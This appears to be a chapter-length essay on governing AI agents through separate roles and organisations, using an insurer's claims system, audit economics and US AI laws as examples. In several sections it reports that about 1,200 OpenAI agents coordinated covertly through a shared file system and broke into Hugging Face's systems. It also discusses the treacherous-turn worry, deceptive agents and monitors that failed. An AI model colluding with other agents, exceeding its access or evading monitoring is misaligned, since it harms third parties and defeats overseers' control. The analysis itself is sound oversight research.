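Critics of legal personhood for AI worry most that it would shield the people behind the machines from liability. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal study of how to trace blame for harm by AI systems, warns that developers and deployers could use it this way. The European Commission declined to adopt a proposal for such personhood from the European Parliament, and EU advisory bodies also rejected the idea. The worry applies directly to A-corps, because Arbel and colleagues would normally limit owners' losses to their stake. If an owner put $10,000 into an A-corp that then caused $1 million of damage, the victims might recover only $10,000. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already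 make owners pay more if they underfund a company or use it to hide fraud, and that people who build or instruct an AI system negligently would remain liable themselves. The victims would still have to win that argument in court to recover more. Arbel and colleagues would also accept unlimited liability if experience showed that it was necessary.

Other objections concern the AI agents themselves. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses, on the grounds that criminals would benefit most. Maarten Herbosch thinks that agents need too much human supervision for personhood to have much appeal, though this objection weakens as agents take on longer tasks. AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so, and an A-corp would give such a system a legal way to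 accumulate wealth. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can confiscate registered assets more easily than hidden ones, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend the legal order they profit from. The second answer is weaker if most A-corps run on the same few models and so share the same faults.

A-corps might also come to control much of the economy, leaving people with little influence over it. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits of automation will go to somebody in any case, and that voters could tax A-corps or exclude them from critical sectors.

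Even if A-corps existed, one set up by the insurer wouldn't be an independent checker. A customer could sue the A-corp in its own name, but the insurer would own it and could still take out its money and close it down.

### Agents that should have stayed separate

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations coordinated with one another in July 2026, when they should have worked separately. Many of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into another company's systems.

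These were separate agents inside one firm, since OpenAI ran them all, but they were separate in name only. Assigning agents to different tasks creates a role boundary only if the boundary holds when the agents have a reason to cross it. On Arbel and colleagues' thick definition, agents that come to share goals might even count as a single agent. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a related question about the incident, whether the top-level agent knew what was happening or its subagents' values had drifted from its own. The answer would matter for preventing a repeat, but in either case OpenAI was the organisation with authority over every agent.

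### A claimant's own agent

Suppose a driver with a damaged car asks a personal AI agent to get the insurance claim paid. The agent fills in the insurer's online form, attaches photographs and answers the follow-up questions. The insurer's engineers still think of the claims system as internal, because they built every agent in it. Reid and colleagues warn against this mistake, because the insurer cannot see or change the instructions given to the claimant's agent.

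An insurer may not notice that a customer has used an AI agent to make a claim, because personal agents and AI browsers can use the same websites as people, and an ordinary claims form doesn't show who filled it in. A company normally puts a new agent through risk and compliance checks, but a consumer can just decide to use one. Payment companies have begun to make such agents visible. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the merchant and the banks can recognise that an agent made the purchase instead of the cardholder.

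Singular governance no longer applies to the system, because the claimant's agent answers to somebody else. The new tier depends on who the claimant is. It would usually be federated for a policyholder who logs in and has accepted the insurer's terms. The other driver in a collision, who claims against the policyholder's cover, may never have agreed to any terms, which would make it an open environment. The insurer's agent could therefore deal with both tiers over the same accident.

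An insurance lawyer might reasonably say that nothing important has changed, because insurers have always dealt with brokers, solicitors and relatives who act for claimants. A claimant who uses an agent should still have to answer for a false claim, just as if a relative had filled in the form. If the claimant is a policyholder, the policy number also provides much of the thin identity missing from the homeowner's story, because it links the claim to a named person.

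This argument is persuasive about liability, but it overlooks how differently an agent can behave from a person. A person whose claim is refused may try once more and then give up, whereas an agent can reword and resubmit the claim all night. If each new version of a bad claim had an independent 10% chance of success, in line with the system's usual error rate, at least one of ten versions would get through with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since the system would often catch the same flaw again, but an agent that learned from each refusal could improve its chances. This could happen without the claimant intending any fraud, as they may have told the agent only to get the claim paid.

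The insurer would also struggle to tell an honest mistake from an attempt to deceive it, because AI agents are not good at this. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceivers won 70% of the time. Between competent human players, the game is roughly even.

For agents that deal with unknown parties, Reid and colleagues suggest a narrow task, few powers and tests in which people play hostile counterparties. The insurer could also accept key facts, such as the date of the accident and the amount claimed, only in fixed fields, and examine any instructions inside a submitted document without following them. Asking claimants to declare that they are using an agent would help with the honest ones, and a limit on resubmissions would work whether or not they declared it.

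## Why separate organisations raise different governance questions

Customers, courts and regulators deal with the insurer as one party, however its engineers divide up the claims system. An outside audit firm is a second party. The argument that this matters for governance runs as follows:

1. Modules of one agent normally share an owner and an objective.
2. Contracts, liability, licences and audits work by influencing parties whose interests can differ.
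3. An experiment that divides work among modules changes which part does what, but leaves the owner and the objective as they were.
4. Such an experiment can therefore show that dividing functions makes a system more competent, but not that dividing authority makes anyone more accountable.

Competence here means how often the system gets the right answer. Accountability means an outsider can find out what went wrong and make the responsible party answer for it.

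Modules share an owner almost by definition, so if the insurer signed a contract with its own checking module and the module broke it, the insurer would owe damages to itself. Separate organisations each have something of their own to lose. A licence is worth something because the body that grants it can take it away. A fine deters a company because the company would rather keep the money, and people trust an audit opinion because the auditor has a reputation to lose. Employees are an intermediate case, because they work inside the firm but have careers of their own.

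If the insurer adds a checking module and bad payments fall from 50 a day to 25, the system has become more competent. But this doesn't help a customer whose valid claim the module refused, and it gives the insurer no new reason to admit to the remaining 25 bad payments. An outside auditor who samples 200 payments a day would stop almost no bad payments, but might force the insurer to disclose how many there are. Similarly, a study showing that outside audits make companies more honest would not show that a checking module catches more mistakes.

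None of this proves that separate organisations do better. That depends partly on whether people with separate interests produce better information than one person paid to be neutral.

### Paying one investigator to look on both sides

Courts give the prosecution and the defence to different lawyers, although one official could in principle look for evidence of both guilt and innocence. In *Advocates*, the economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) attributed this separation to the difficulty of designing pay for such an official. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restated and extended their model in *Sequential Advocacy*.

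A version of the model applies to the insurer. Suppose a claims manager can refuse a large claim, pay it in full, or make a standard part payment. There may be evidence for refusing, such as an old photograph of the same dent, and there may be evidence for paying in full, such as a surveyor's report. The manager departs from the standard payment only when all the evidence points one way. Searching for each kind of evidence costs an investigator $100 in time and has a 30% chance of success.

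Dewatripont and Tirole assume that a contract can't reward effort or evidence directly, because both are hard to verify. The decision is easier to verify, so the investigator's fee has to depend on that. Suppose one investigator is responsible for both searches and earns a fee whenever the manager departs from the standard payment:

- After one search, the chance of earning the fee is 30%.
- After both searches, it is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. In another 9% of cases both searches succeed, the evidence cancels out and the investigator earns nothing.

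The second search costs another $100 but adds only 12 percentage points to the chance of a fee, so the investigator will do it only if the fee is at least $100 ÷ 0.12, or about $833. At that fee, the manager pays an average of 0.42 × $833, or about $350, for work that cost $200.

More generally, if a search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, the second search adds *x*(1 − 2*x*) to the chance of a fee, so the fee must be at least *K* ÷ [*x*(1 − 2*x*)]. This minimum grows without limit as *x* approaches one half. Above one half, a second search makes the investigator less likely to be paid, so no fee is high enough. Paying for the standard decision as well doesn't help, because the investigator could earn that money by doing nothing. The decision is the same whether the investigator found strong evidence on both sides or didn't search at all.

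Now suppose the manager hires two investigators and pays one only if the claim is refused and the other only if it is paid in full. Each earns the fee when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time, so a fee of about $476, or *K* ÷ [*x*(1 − *x*)], is enough. Each investigator then earns $100 on average, and the manager gets the same evidence for $200. The scheme still works when *x* is above one half.

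Beniers and colleagues found that when evidence can turn up at different times, one investigator's early find can remove the other's incentive to keep searching. Once one has found grounds for refusal, the other can at most bring the decision back to the standard payment, which earns no reward. To keep the second investigator working, the manager has to reward the standard decision too, and will sometimes reward an investigator who has done no work. Beniers and colleagues suggest letting one investigator search first and then setting the other's fee based on the result. Most European governments prepare their budgets in a similar order, with spending ministries asking for money before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Searching in turn makes the decision slower or, if time is short, means each side searches less.

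In the model, nobody can forge or hide evidence, which favours the case for advocates. The assumption that contracts reward only the decision matters less than one might expect, because *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, lets contracts reward the information too and still concludes that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

This problem mostly disappears for an AI module, because the insurer's engineers can instruct one module to run both searches and can check the logs to see that it did. The module earns no fee and gains nothing by doing less work. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument therefore supports separating roles when the insurer has to pay somebody whose work it can't observe, but not splitting a module in two.

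In the model, the advocates need different rewards, but they don't need to belong to separate organisations. For example, a state may pay both the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, and the ministers who argue over a budget belong to one government. Separate ownership matters when one of the parties can choose the checker or change the checker's reward.

### When the audited company pays the auditor

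The Indian state of Gujarat had outside auditors, but the companies they audited controlled their pay. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. An audit firm would visit the plant in three seasons, measure its pollution and report to the state regulator.

The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

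Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
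- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers sent the colleges to a sample of these plants too. The auditors had reported 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed the plant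 to be within the limit.

The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80% but did not end them. At these plants, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 that took part in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant had not chosen and paid it. Better auditors can't explain this difference, because the firms were the same. They already knew how to measure pollution, and they reported it more honestly when doing so no longer lost them business.

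About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new arrangement. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. It had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Accurate reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator had the power to act on them.

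Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, and they argue that each depends on the others. Without repeat measurements, for instance, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had their own effect, but the researchers had not randomised the timing.

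The experiment compared only two kinds of outside audit, so it can't show that outside checkers are better than inside ones, whether employees or software. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that a separate legal identity, a licence and the threat of losing it are not enough to make auditors report accurately.

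The insurer could easily repeat the mistake made in Gujarat by letting its claims manager pick the audit firm and renew its contract each year. A regulator could instead assign the firm, pay it from a levy on all insurers, and have someone else recheck a fifth of its work, or 40 of the 200 claims sampled each day.

### Objections to the distinction

One objection is that no clear line separates a society of voices inside a model from a society of agents outside it. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take this view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on the study of reasoning models that seem to argue with themselves. The three imagine an agent that starts an internal debate when it faces a hard problem. One of the voices then starts its own debate about a smaller problem, and each debate ends when its problem is solved. They expect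 agents and people to form larger institutions in a similar way. They point out that "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are courtroom roles that work whoever fills them, and they think an agent's identity will matter less than its ability to follow the rules of its role.

They may well be right about reasoning. Whatever helps a committee think clearly might also help a chain of thought, and they note that AI researchers have made little use of a century of research on teams. But the rules for a judge's slot also bar parties to the case from filling it and the losing side from dismissing the judge. One model that plays the prosecutor, the defender and the judge may argue the case very well while breaking both rules. A group that dissolves when its problem is solved also can't answer for the result a year later.

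Evans and colleagues seem to accept much of this when they discuss government. They write that "no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself", and suggest that a labour department's AI system could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. That example depends on the labour department being separate from the company.

In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, a 2018 book chapter since revised to cover agents built on language models, Boer and Sileno start from the software around the model. Researchers have long used the term "electronic institution" for a computer system designed around norms, roles and obligations. Boer and Sileno argue that when a company deploys an agent to carry out financial contracts or sort medical patients, the architecture itself "enacts an institutional arrangement". It determines who can see what, who may act, who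 must supply evidence and who can contest a decision. On this view, the insurer already runs a small institution, whether or not it hires an auditor.

Engineers who write the software for an AI agent also shape how it is governed. If the insurer's harness keeps no record of why the agent refused a claim, for example, the customer's right to appeal is much less useful. Code can also enforce some rules, such as a ban on releasing money, more reliably than an office manual can.

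Boer and Sileno themselves answer the objection by distinguishing an external view, in which a system acts as one unit, from an internal view of its many parts. The law takes the external view and places obligations on the provider and the deployer of an AI system as single entities, however many components the system has. The insurer can rewrite the harness that assigns the checker its duty, whereas a company can't rewrite contract law when it loses a case.

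AI agents might also respond to incentives directly. Arbel and colleagues' idea of thick identity relies on this, since they hope the law could deter an agent by taking away money it needs. The insurer might try something similar on a small scale by giving its checking agent a computing budget that shrinks each time it approves a bad payment. If the agent cared about its budget, there would be a real difference of interests inside one firm.

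Törnberg leaves open how well this would work. Human institutions rely on lasting identities, reputations and reciprocity, but an operator can copy an agent, replace it or change its settings, and agents "may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways". Accountability should therefore rest on identifiable people or organisations that operate the agents, with records of what each agent did and which model it used. MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that Törnberg designed and runs, follows this rule. Törnberg also proposes experiments that place matched groups of agents under different rules, which could show how they respond to rewards and penalties.

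Even if the agents responded to incentives just as people do, the insurer would still set the checking agent's budget and could restore it after a bad quarter. A budget cut would also not compensate the customer. Such incentives might make the checking agent more careful, but the insurer would still control the penalty for its own mistakes.

### The case for independent judgement

Sawaf (2026) makes a strong philosophical case for separation in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*. Sawaf compares governance to refereeing and licensing, where the authority to judge must come from somewhere other than the party being judged. If a football team officiates its own match, there is no referee, and a licence that drivers issue to themselves is not a licence. Sawaf applies the same reasoning to AI companies that write their own safety thresholds, run their own tests and decide whether to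 release their own models.

Sawaf then imagines a system that checks its own outputs flawlessly, and argues that it still would not be governed, because nobody else could verify its checks. This separates capability, which is what a mechanism can do, from legitimacy, which depends on whether others can confirm what it did. The insurer might truthfully announce that its system catches 450 of the 500 claims it should refuse each day. A customer or regulator with only the insurer's word could not tell whether this was true.

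An internal checker can also be overruled. As an illustration rather than as evidence, Sawaf cites a press report that OpenAI's safety staff warned about a plan to allow adult content for age-verified users, and that the company went ahead anyway. A better checker can't resolve this kind of conflict, because the staff had already noticed the problem but lacked the authority to stop the plan.

To support the general principle, Sawaf lists courts, financial audits, bank supervision, drug approval and professional licensing as fields that came to separate the judge from the judged. These precedents are good evidence that societies keep choosing separation, but weaker evidence that separation is enough. Sawaf says that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 wrote auditors' independence into American law after earlier arrangements had failed. Duflo and colleagues mention the same Act while explaining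 that they know of no reform that fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. The Act created a body to oversee auditors but did not include the compulsory rotation that three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported.

Sawaf's remedy is a separate layer of software between an AI system and its users. It would intercept every request and response, and work as fast as the AI system does. The AI company could not produce or host the layer, which would answer to somebody else. Outsiders could then observe the system while it runs, which ordinary regulators cannot do, though Sawaf leaves the testing to later research. The design requirements leave out who chooses the layer's supplier and who pays. If AI companies did both, suppliers could compete to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors had.

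Törnberg supports separation more cautiously. Separation is one of seven principles that Törnberg draws from research on organisations, applies to institutions made up of AI agents, and illustrates with AI-run science. The last column of this table covers how far the insurer could follow each principle without involving anyone else.

| Principle | Example from AI-run science | Could the insurer do it alone? |
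|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators must review other work to earn the right to submit their own | No, it needs several operators |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers only while they perform well, and authors can appeal | Partly, but an independent appeal needs an outsider |
| Functional differentiation | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound separately from whether it is important | Yes |
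| Independent perspectives | Reviewers use different models, work for different operators and record their views before comparing them | Partly, because it can vary the models but not the operator |
| Criticism and correction | Researchers earn credit for replications, and the record shows which findings no longer stand | Yes |
| Human direction | People set the goals and agents choose the methods | Yes, though its customers might have no say |
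| Adaptation | Organisers compare different rules by experiment and revise them | Yes |

Functional differentiation means assigning functions to separate roles when they need different standards of judgement or create conflicting incentives. Scientific journals have traditionally judged both whether a finding is sound and whether it deserves attention. Because journals had limited space, replications and negative results were often hard to publish even when they were sound. An insurer could face a similar conflict if the same agent decided whether claims were valid and tried to keep the quarter's payments within a target.

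But the insurer could separate those two jobs itself, so the principle alone is a reason to divide functions but not ownership. Törnberg's rules on appeals and on using reviewers from different operators are a better argument for outside organisations. Törnberg also leaves open whether dividing functions makes judgements more reliable without harming coordination.

Armesto and Kolb call the opposite mistake "institutional exuberance", the belief that more voices must mean more reliable answers. Their warning about shared blind spots also applies to Sawaf's argument. Sawaf expects a system and its internal checker to fail together because they share foundations, but an outside checker that rented the same model would share them too. Even an audit firm chosen by a regulator and paid by a public fund might then approve the same 50 bad payments a day in good faith. The insurer would still make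 those payments, although it would have someone else to hold responsible.

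## Timescale as a reason to separate roles

Timescale is the first of the three guides Armesto and Kolb propose for placing a role boundary. An audit firm that visits the insurer once a year can't stop a payment made months earlier, however honest and independent the firm is. A checking module can stop a payment, but only if it finishes its check before the money moves.

### Fast parts and slow connections

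In 1962, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave a general reason for dividing a system at the points where speeds differ. He imagined a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

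Suppose the temperature difference between two cubicles in one room halves every hour, and the difference between two rooms halves every two days. After six hours, a 16-degree difference between the cubicles has shrunk to a quarter of a degree, while the same difference between the rooms is still almost 15 degrees.

Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Interactions within each part are strong and fast, while those between parts are weak and slow. In the short run, each part behaves almost as if the others didn't exist. In the long run, the parts affect one another only through overall quantities, so by then one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building's temperature. Simon saw the same pattern in companies, where people deal mostly with colleagues in their own department. He thought senior managers probably also plan further ahead than junior ones and confer at longer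 intervals.

The insurer's claims agent may consult the policy records dozens of times in the few seconds it takes to settle a claim. The department that sets premiums needs only the month's totals. A boundary between the agent and that department causes little disruption, because few messages cross it and none is urgent. A boundary between the agent and the policy records would delay every claim if the agent had to request permission for each lookup.

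Anyone who checks slowly has to look at individual claims as well as totals, though. The 50 bad payments make up about 0.5% of each day's payments, so the monthly total would hardly change if their number doubled.

A designer also needs to measure how separate the parts are, because a single shared channel can destroy near-decomposability. In the July 2026 incident, for example, OpenAI's agents turned a shared file system into a message board and exchanged about 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

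### A verdict that arrives late

The formal model in the squirrel paper has two speeds of control. A planner chooses an "option", an action that takes some time, such as leaping to a branch or hiding a nut. A local controller carries it out through many small movements, correcting them along the way. Armesto and Kolb expect local control to help most when something hidden affects the action immediately and changes quickly. For example, a squirrel whose branch bends too far has no time to plan a new route. In an AI agent without local control, they would expect slower recovery from small disturbances and more repair afterwards, even if the agent still finished the task.

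Verification can be slower than either. The model writes the verdict on an action at step *t* as

*v*(*t* + Δ) = *V*(*τ*, *η*),

where Δ is the delay, *τ* is the record of what the agent did between *t* and *t* + Δ, and *η* stands for the checker's specification and tolerances. A leaping squirrel finds out within moments whether it has landed, but it may not find out for weeks whether a nut is still where it buried it. The insurer's software can test within milliseconds whether a policy has expired. A dispute over whether the insurer should have refused a claim might take a year.

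The model then feeds the verdict into the agent's memory. Taken literally, the equation uses the verdict from *t* + Δ to update the memory at *t* + 1, which is impossible if Δ is longer than one step. The sensible reading is that the agent keeps working with its existing memory until the verdict arrives. With a delay of a week, the insurer's agent would decide another 70,000 claims before it could learn from a mistake.

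The paper's cost formula includes delay and repair, but it doesn't separate repairable mistakes from irreparable ones. The insurer needs that distinction to decide where a check must go.

### What a late check costs

Let *R* be the time between an act and the moment it becomes irreversible. If Δ is shorter than *R*, a check can prevent the harm. If Δ is longer, the check comes too late for that case and can only stop similar errors in future. Until it arrives, the errors accumulate:

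exposure = errors per day × loss per error × days of delay.

For the insurer, each day of delay costs $100,000.

| Check | Delay | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check before payment | Seconds | None, for the errors it catches |
| Weekly review | 7 days | $700,000 |
| Annual audit | 365 days | $36.5 million |

The last two figures assume that the fault begins just after a review, that the next review recognises it, and that the insurer corrects it the same day. A fault that began at a random moment would cost half as much on average. If each weekly review had only an even chance of recognising the fault, recognising it would take two reviews on average, and the expected loss for a fault that began just after a review would be $1.4 million.

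Speed also doesn't make up for poor detection. An automated check that misses half the bad payments still lets through $50,000 a day, or $18.25 million a year.

The insurer can sometimes lengthen *R* instead of shortening Δ. If it held every payment for two days, a check that took one day could prevent a loss. But about 9,500 honest claimants a day would wait two days longer for their money, so the insurer might hold only large payments and first payments to an unfamiliar garage. The insurer can reverse a refusal at any time, but the customer's loss may already be permanent. For example, a driver who can't afford to repair a van might lose work within a week.

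The rule therefore requires a fast check before any irreversible action. It is not a reason to have another company run that check, and doing so would add delay if each claim had to be sent to that company and back.

### When people can't keep up

If the insurer asked people to approve each payment before sending it, the volume of claims would soon lead to what Reid and colleagues call oversight saturation, in which agents outpace their reviewers.

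Suppose the insurer has ten reviewers and each can examine 80 claims a day with care. Together they can examine 800 of the 10,000 claims. If they keep to their standard, the backlog grows by 9,200 claims a day, and after a week a new claim would wait about 80 days. If they instead clear the queue every day, each has to decide 1,000 claims in eight hours, or about 29 seconds per claim. Managers would notice an 80-day wait immediately, but they could easily mistake an empty queue for good oversight.

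Reid and colleagues describe several ways scrutiny then fails. Reviewers come to trust the system's output and stop forming their own view of the case (automation bias). Repeated requests for approval tire them until they approve by reflex. Over a longer period, they may lose the skill to judge a claim at all. All this can happen well before any serious error gets through.

Managers can look for signs of saturation in how long reviewers spend on each case, how long cases wait in the queue and how often reviewers overrule the agent. They can also give reviewers plenty of time to check a set of past claims, and compare the problems found with those caught on an ordinary day. Reid and colleagues propose that once reviewers reach their workload cap, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

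They also recommend sorting actions by risk. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people examine those that are irreversible, unusual or high-impact. The insurer's ten reviewers could then spend their 800 examinations on the claims where a late discovery would cost the most. The reviewers would need the power to stop the agent and reverse actions it had prepared, since otherwise their objections could have no effect. Reid and colleagues would reserve some decisions for people alone, which keeps reviewers engaged and maintains their skills.

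### Deadlines in law

Three American states have set timescales in law for developers of the most powerful AI models. These laws show which questions legislators want answered quickly and which can wait, though they don't cover an insurer that only uses such a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, unless the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (DLA Piper, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the Act's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or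 learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If life is in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Illinois went further. Its law, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the compulsory independent audit as its main addition to the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains four timescales:

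- 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent danger to life
- 72 hours to report other critical safety incidents
- Three months between summaries of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, unless the parties set another schedule
- One year between independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028

The reporting deadlines limit only part of the delay, because they start when the developer learns of an incident, not when it happens. According to OpenAI's own account of the July 2026 incident, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between July 11 and 13. OpenAI found the connection on July 20 and disclosed it publicly the next day. It would have met a 72-hour deadline, but the deadline would not have helped it notice the break-in sooner.

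An annual audit would also have missed a three-day attack while it was under way, but the auditor could have checked beforehand whether the company was able to notice one. In Illinois, the auditor must examine a developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to make them work. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

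The law forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and it forbids fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants did in Gujarat, so it could favour a lenient one.

### Why faster checks don't replace slow ones

If exposure grows with delay, the insurer might reasonably conclude that it should check everything within seconds and drop the annual audit. Auditors visit once a year partly because people are slow and expensive, and software is faster and cheaper. The July incident partly supports this objection. OpenAI later ran the automated review system from its products on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. An alarm within minutes would have been far more useful than a report within 72 hours.

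The objection holds for errors that are visible in a single case. If a policy has expired, the insurer gains nothing by waiting a week to find out. But some errors are visible only across many cases, and the evidence for them can take months to build up.

Suppose a garage adds $200 to every repair bill it sends an insurer. Honest bills for similar work average $2,000 and typically vary by about $600 (their standard deviation), so no single bill looks suspicious. The average of *n* bills varies by only $600 ÷ √*n*. The extra $200 stands out once it is three times that amount, which takes (3 × 600 ÷ 200)² = 81 bills, or about 40 weeks at two bills a week. A faster computer can't shorten the wait, because most of the bills don't exist yet. Bills the garage sent to other insurers could shorten it, if those insurers agreed to share them.

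Chance variation is also a reason to change rules and targets slowly. Even if nothing about the claims system changes, the number of bad payments will be between about 37 and 63 on most days. A manager who tightened the rules after a day with 60 and relaxed them after a day with 40 would mostly be reacting to chance. Over a week, the usual range is about 315 to 385. If the true rate rose by a fifth, to 60 a day, a single day's count would look normal, but the weekly count would be about 420, well above the usual range.

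People have to decide what the system should aim for, because more data won't settle it. A stricter checker refuses more bad claims but also more honest ones, so somebody has to decide how many honest customers the insurer will turn away to save $100,000. A fast check can apply that decision 10,000 times a day, but people need time to make it because they have to hear from customers and see what happened to those whose claims the system refused.

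Someone also has to test the module that does the fast check. When the module wrongly accepts a claim, it records the claim as correct, so the mistake will not appear in its logs. Suppose the insurer's module normally stops half of the bad payments, and a software update disables it the day after the annual audit. The insurer would lose another $50,000 a day, or $18.25 million before the next audit. An employee could limit the extra loss to about $350,000 by planting a few known bad claims in the queue every week, provided the first test revealed the fault. The annual audit can then check whether anyone is running these tests.

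OpenAI had some of the fast checks it needed. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and staff traced the activity to agents using a shared system as a message board. According to OpenAI, the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The company had also chosen to run its tests without the automated review system. Faster software wouldn't have corrected either judgement. Somebody with more time and enough authority might have corrected them by asking which alerts should stop a test and which protections should stay on during one.

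Such a person could work for the same company. A difference in timescale alone doesn't even require a second agent, since a squirrel uses the same brain to leap in an instant and to recover nuts weeks after burying them. The insurer's weekly review could be a module that runs every Monday.

But slow checks are easier to skip than fast ones. If the check before payment stops working, the insurer can set the system to hold all payments until somebody repairs the check. When a busy manager postpones the Monday review, payments continue and nobody complains, although each missed week can add $700,000 to the exposure. An audit date set by law or contract is harder to postpone, because somebody outside the company is expecting the report.

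## Information access as a reason to separate roles

The law can require an auditor to review the insurer every year, but the auditor can judge only what the insurer lets them see. Information access is the second of Armesto and Kolb's guides to placing a role boundary. It can justify a boundary because the people in a role need information that others should not have, or because they judge better without information that others have.

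Suppose the police give an insurer's fraud investigator a list of garages they suspect. The investigator needs the list, but the claims agent writes to garages every day and might reveal it, so the insurer has good reason to keep it from the agent. Now suppose a checker reviews the agent's decision to pay $2,000 for a repair. If the checker sees that figure first, it may look for reasons why $2,000 is right, even if it would have estimated $1,400 from the photographs alone, so this boundary should keep the agent's figure from the checker.

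Armesto and Kolb's rule is to consider separating roles whose access differs, but it doesn't specify which role should see more. Suppose the agent wrote a persuasive but mistaken note for 30 of the insurer's 50 bad payments. For the other 20, the note quotes the exclusion that should have stopped the payment, but the agent misread that exclusion. A checker that reads the notes may be persuaded to approve the 30, while one that never reads them may miss the 20. The insurer could have the checker record one verdict before reading the note and another afterwards, and hold the payment if either is a refusal. That might catch all 50, but it would also give the checker two chances to hold up an honest claim.

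The same conflict arises between people. The claims manager knows which garages send odd bills and which parts of the policy database are out of date, but may have a bonus that depends on not mentioning these problems. An outside auditor has no such bonus but doesn't know where to look. The auditor can learn by spending time with the insurer's staff, but may then become reluctant to embarrass them.

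### A writer, a fact-checker and a critic

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system that writes short documents and gives one of its two checkers more information than the other. An agent, the Composer, drafts the text from source material. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft out of 100 for clarity, coherence and completeness. A draft that scores below 85 goes back to the Composer with comments from both checkers. Four other agents deal with the user, route the work, file documents and condense long histories.

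The Critic never sees the sources. Waites reasons that a reviewer who knows the evidence may fill gaps in an argument without noticing them, which a reader with only the finished document can't do.

The system worked on 474 tasks in early 2026, using only Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. It completed 327 of them, at an average cost of 29 cents. The Corroborator classed 52% of the documents it reviewed as fabricated. The Critic's scores rose by an average of 79% between the first and final drafts, and tasks took 4.3 rounds on average.

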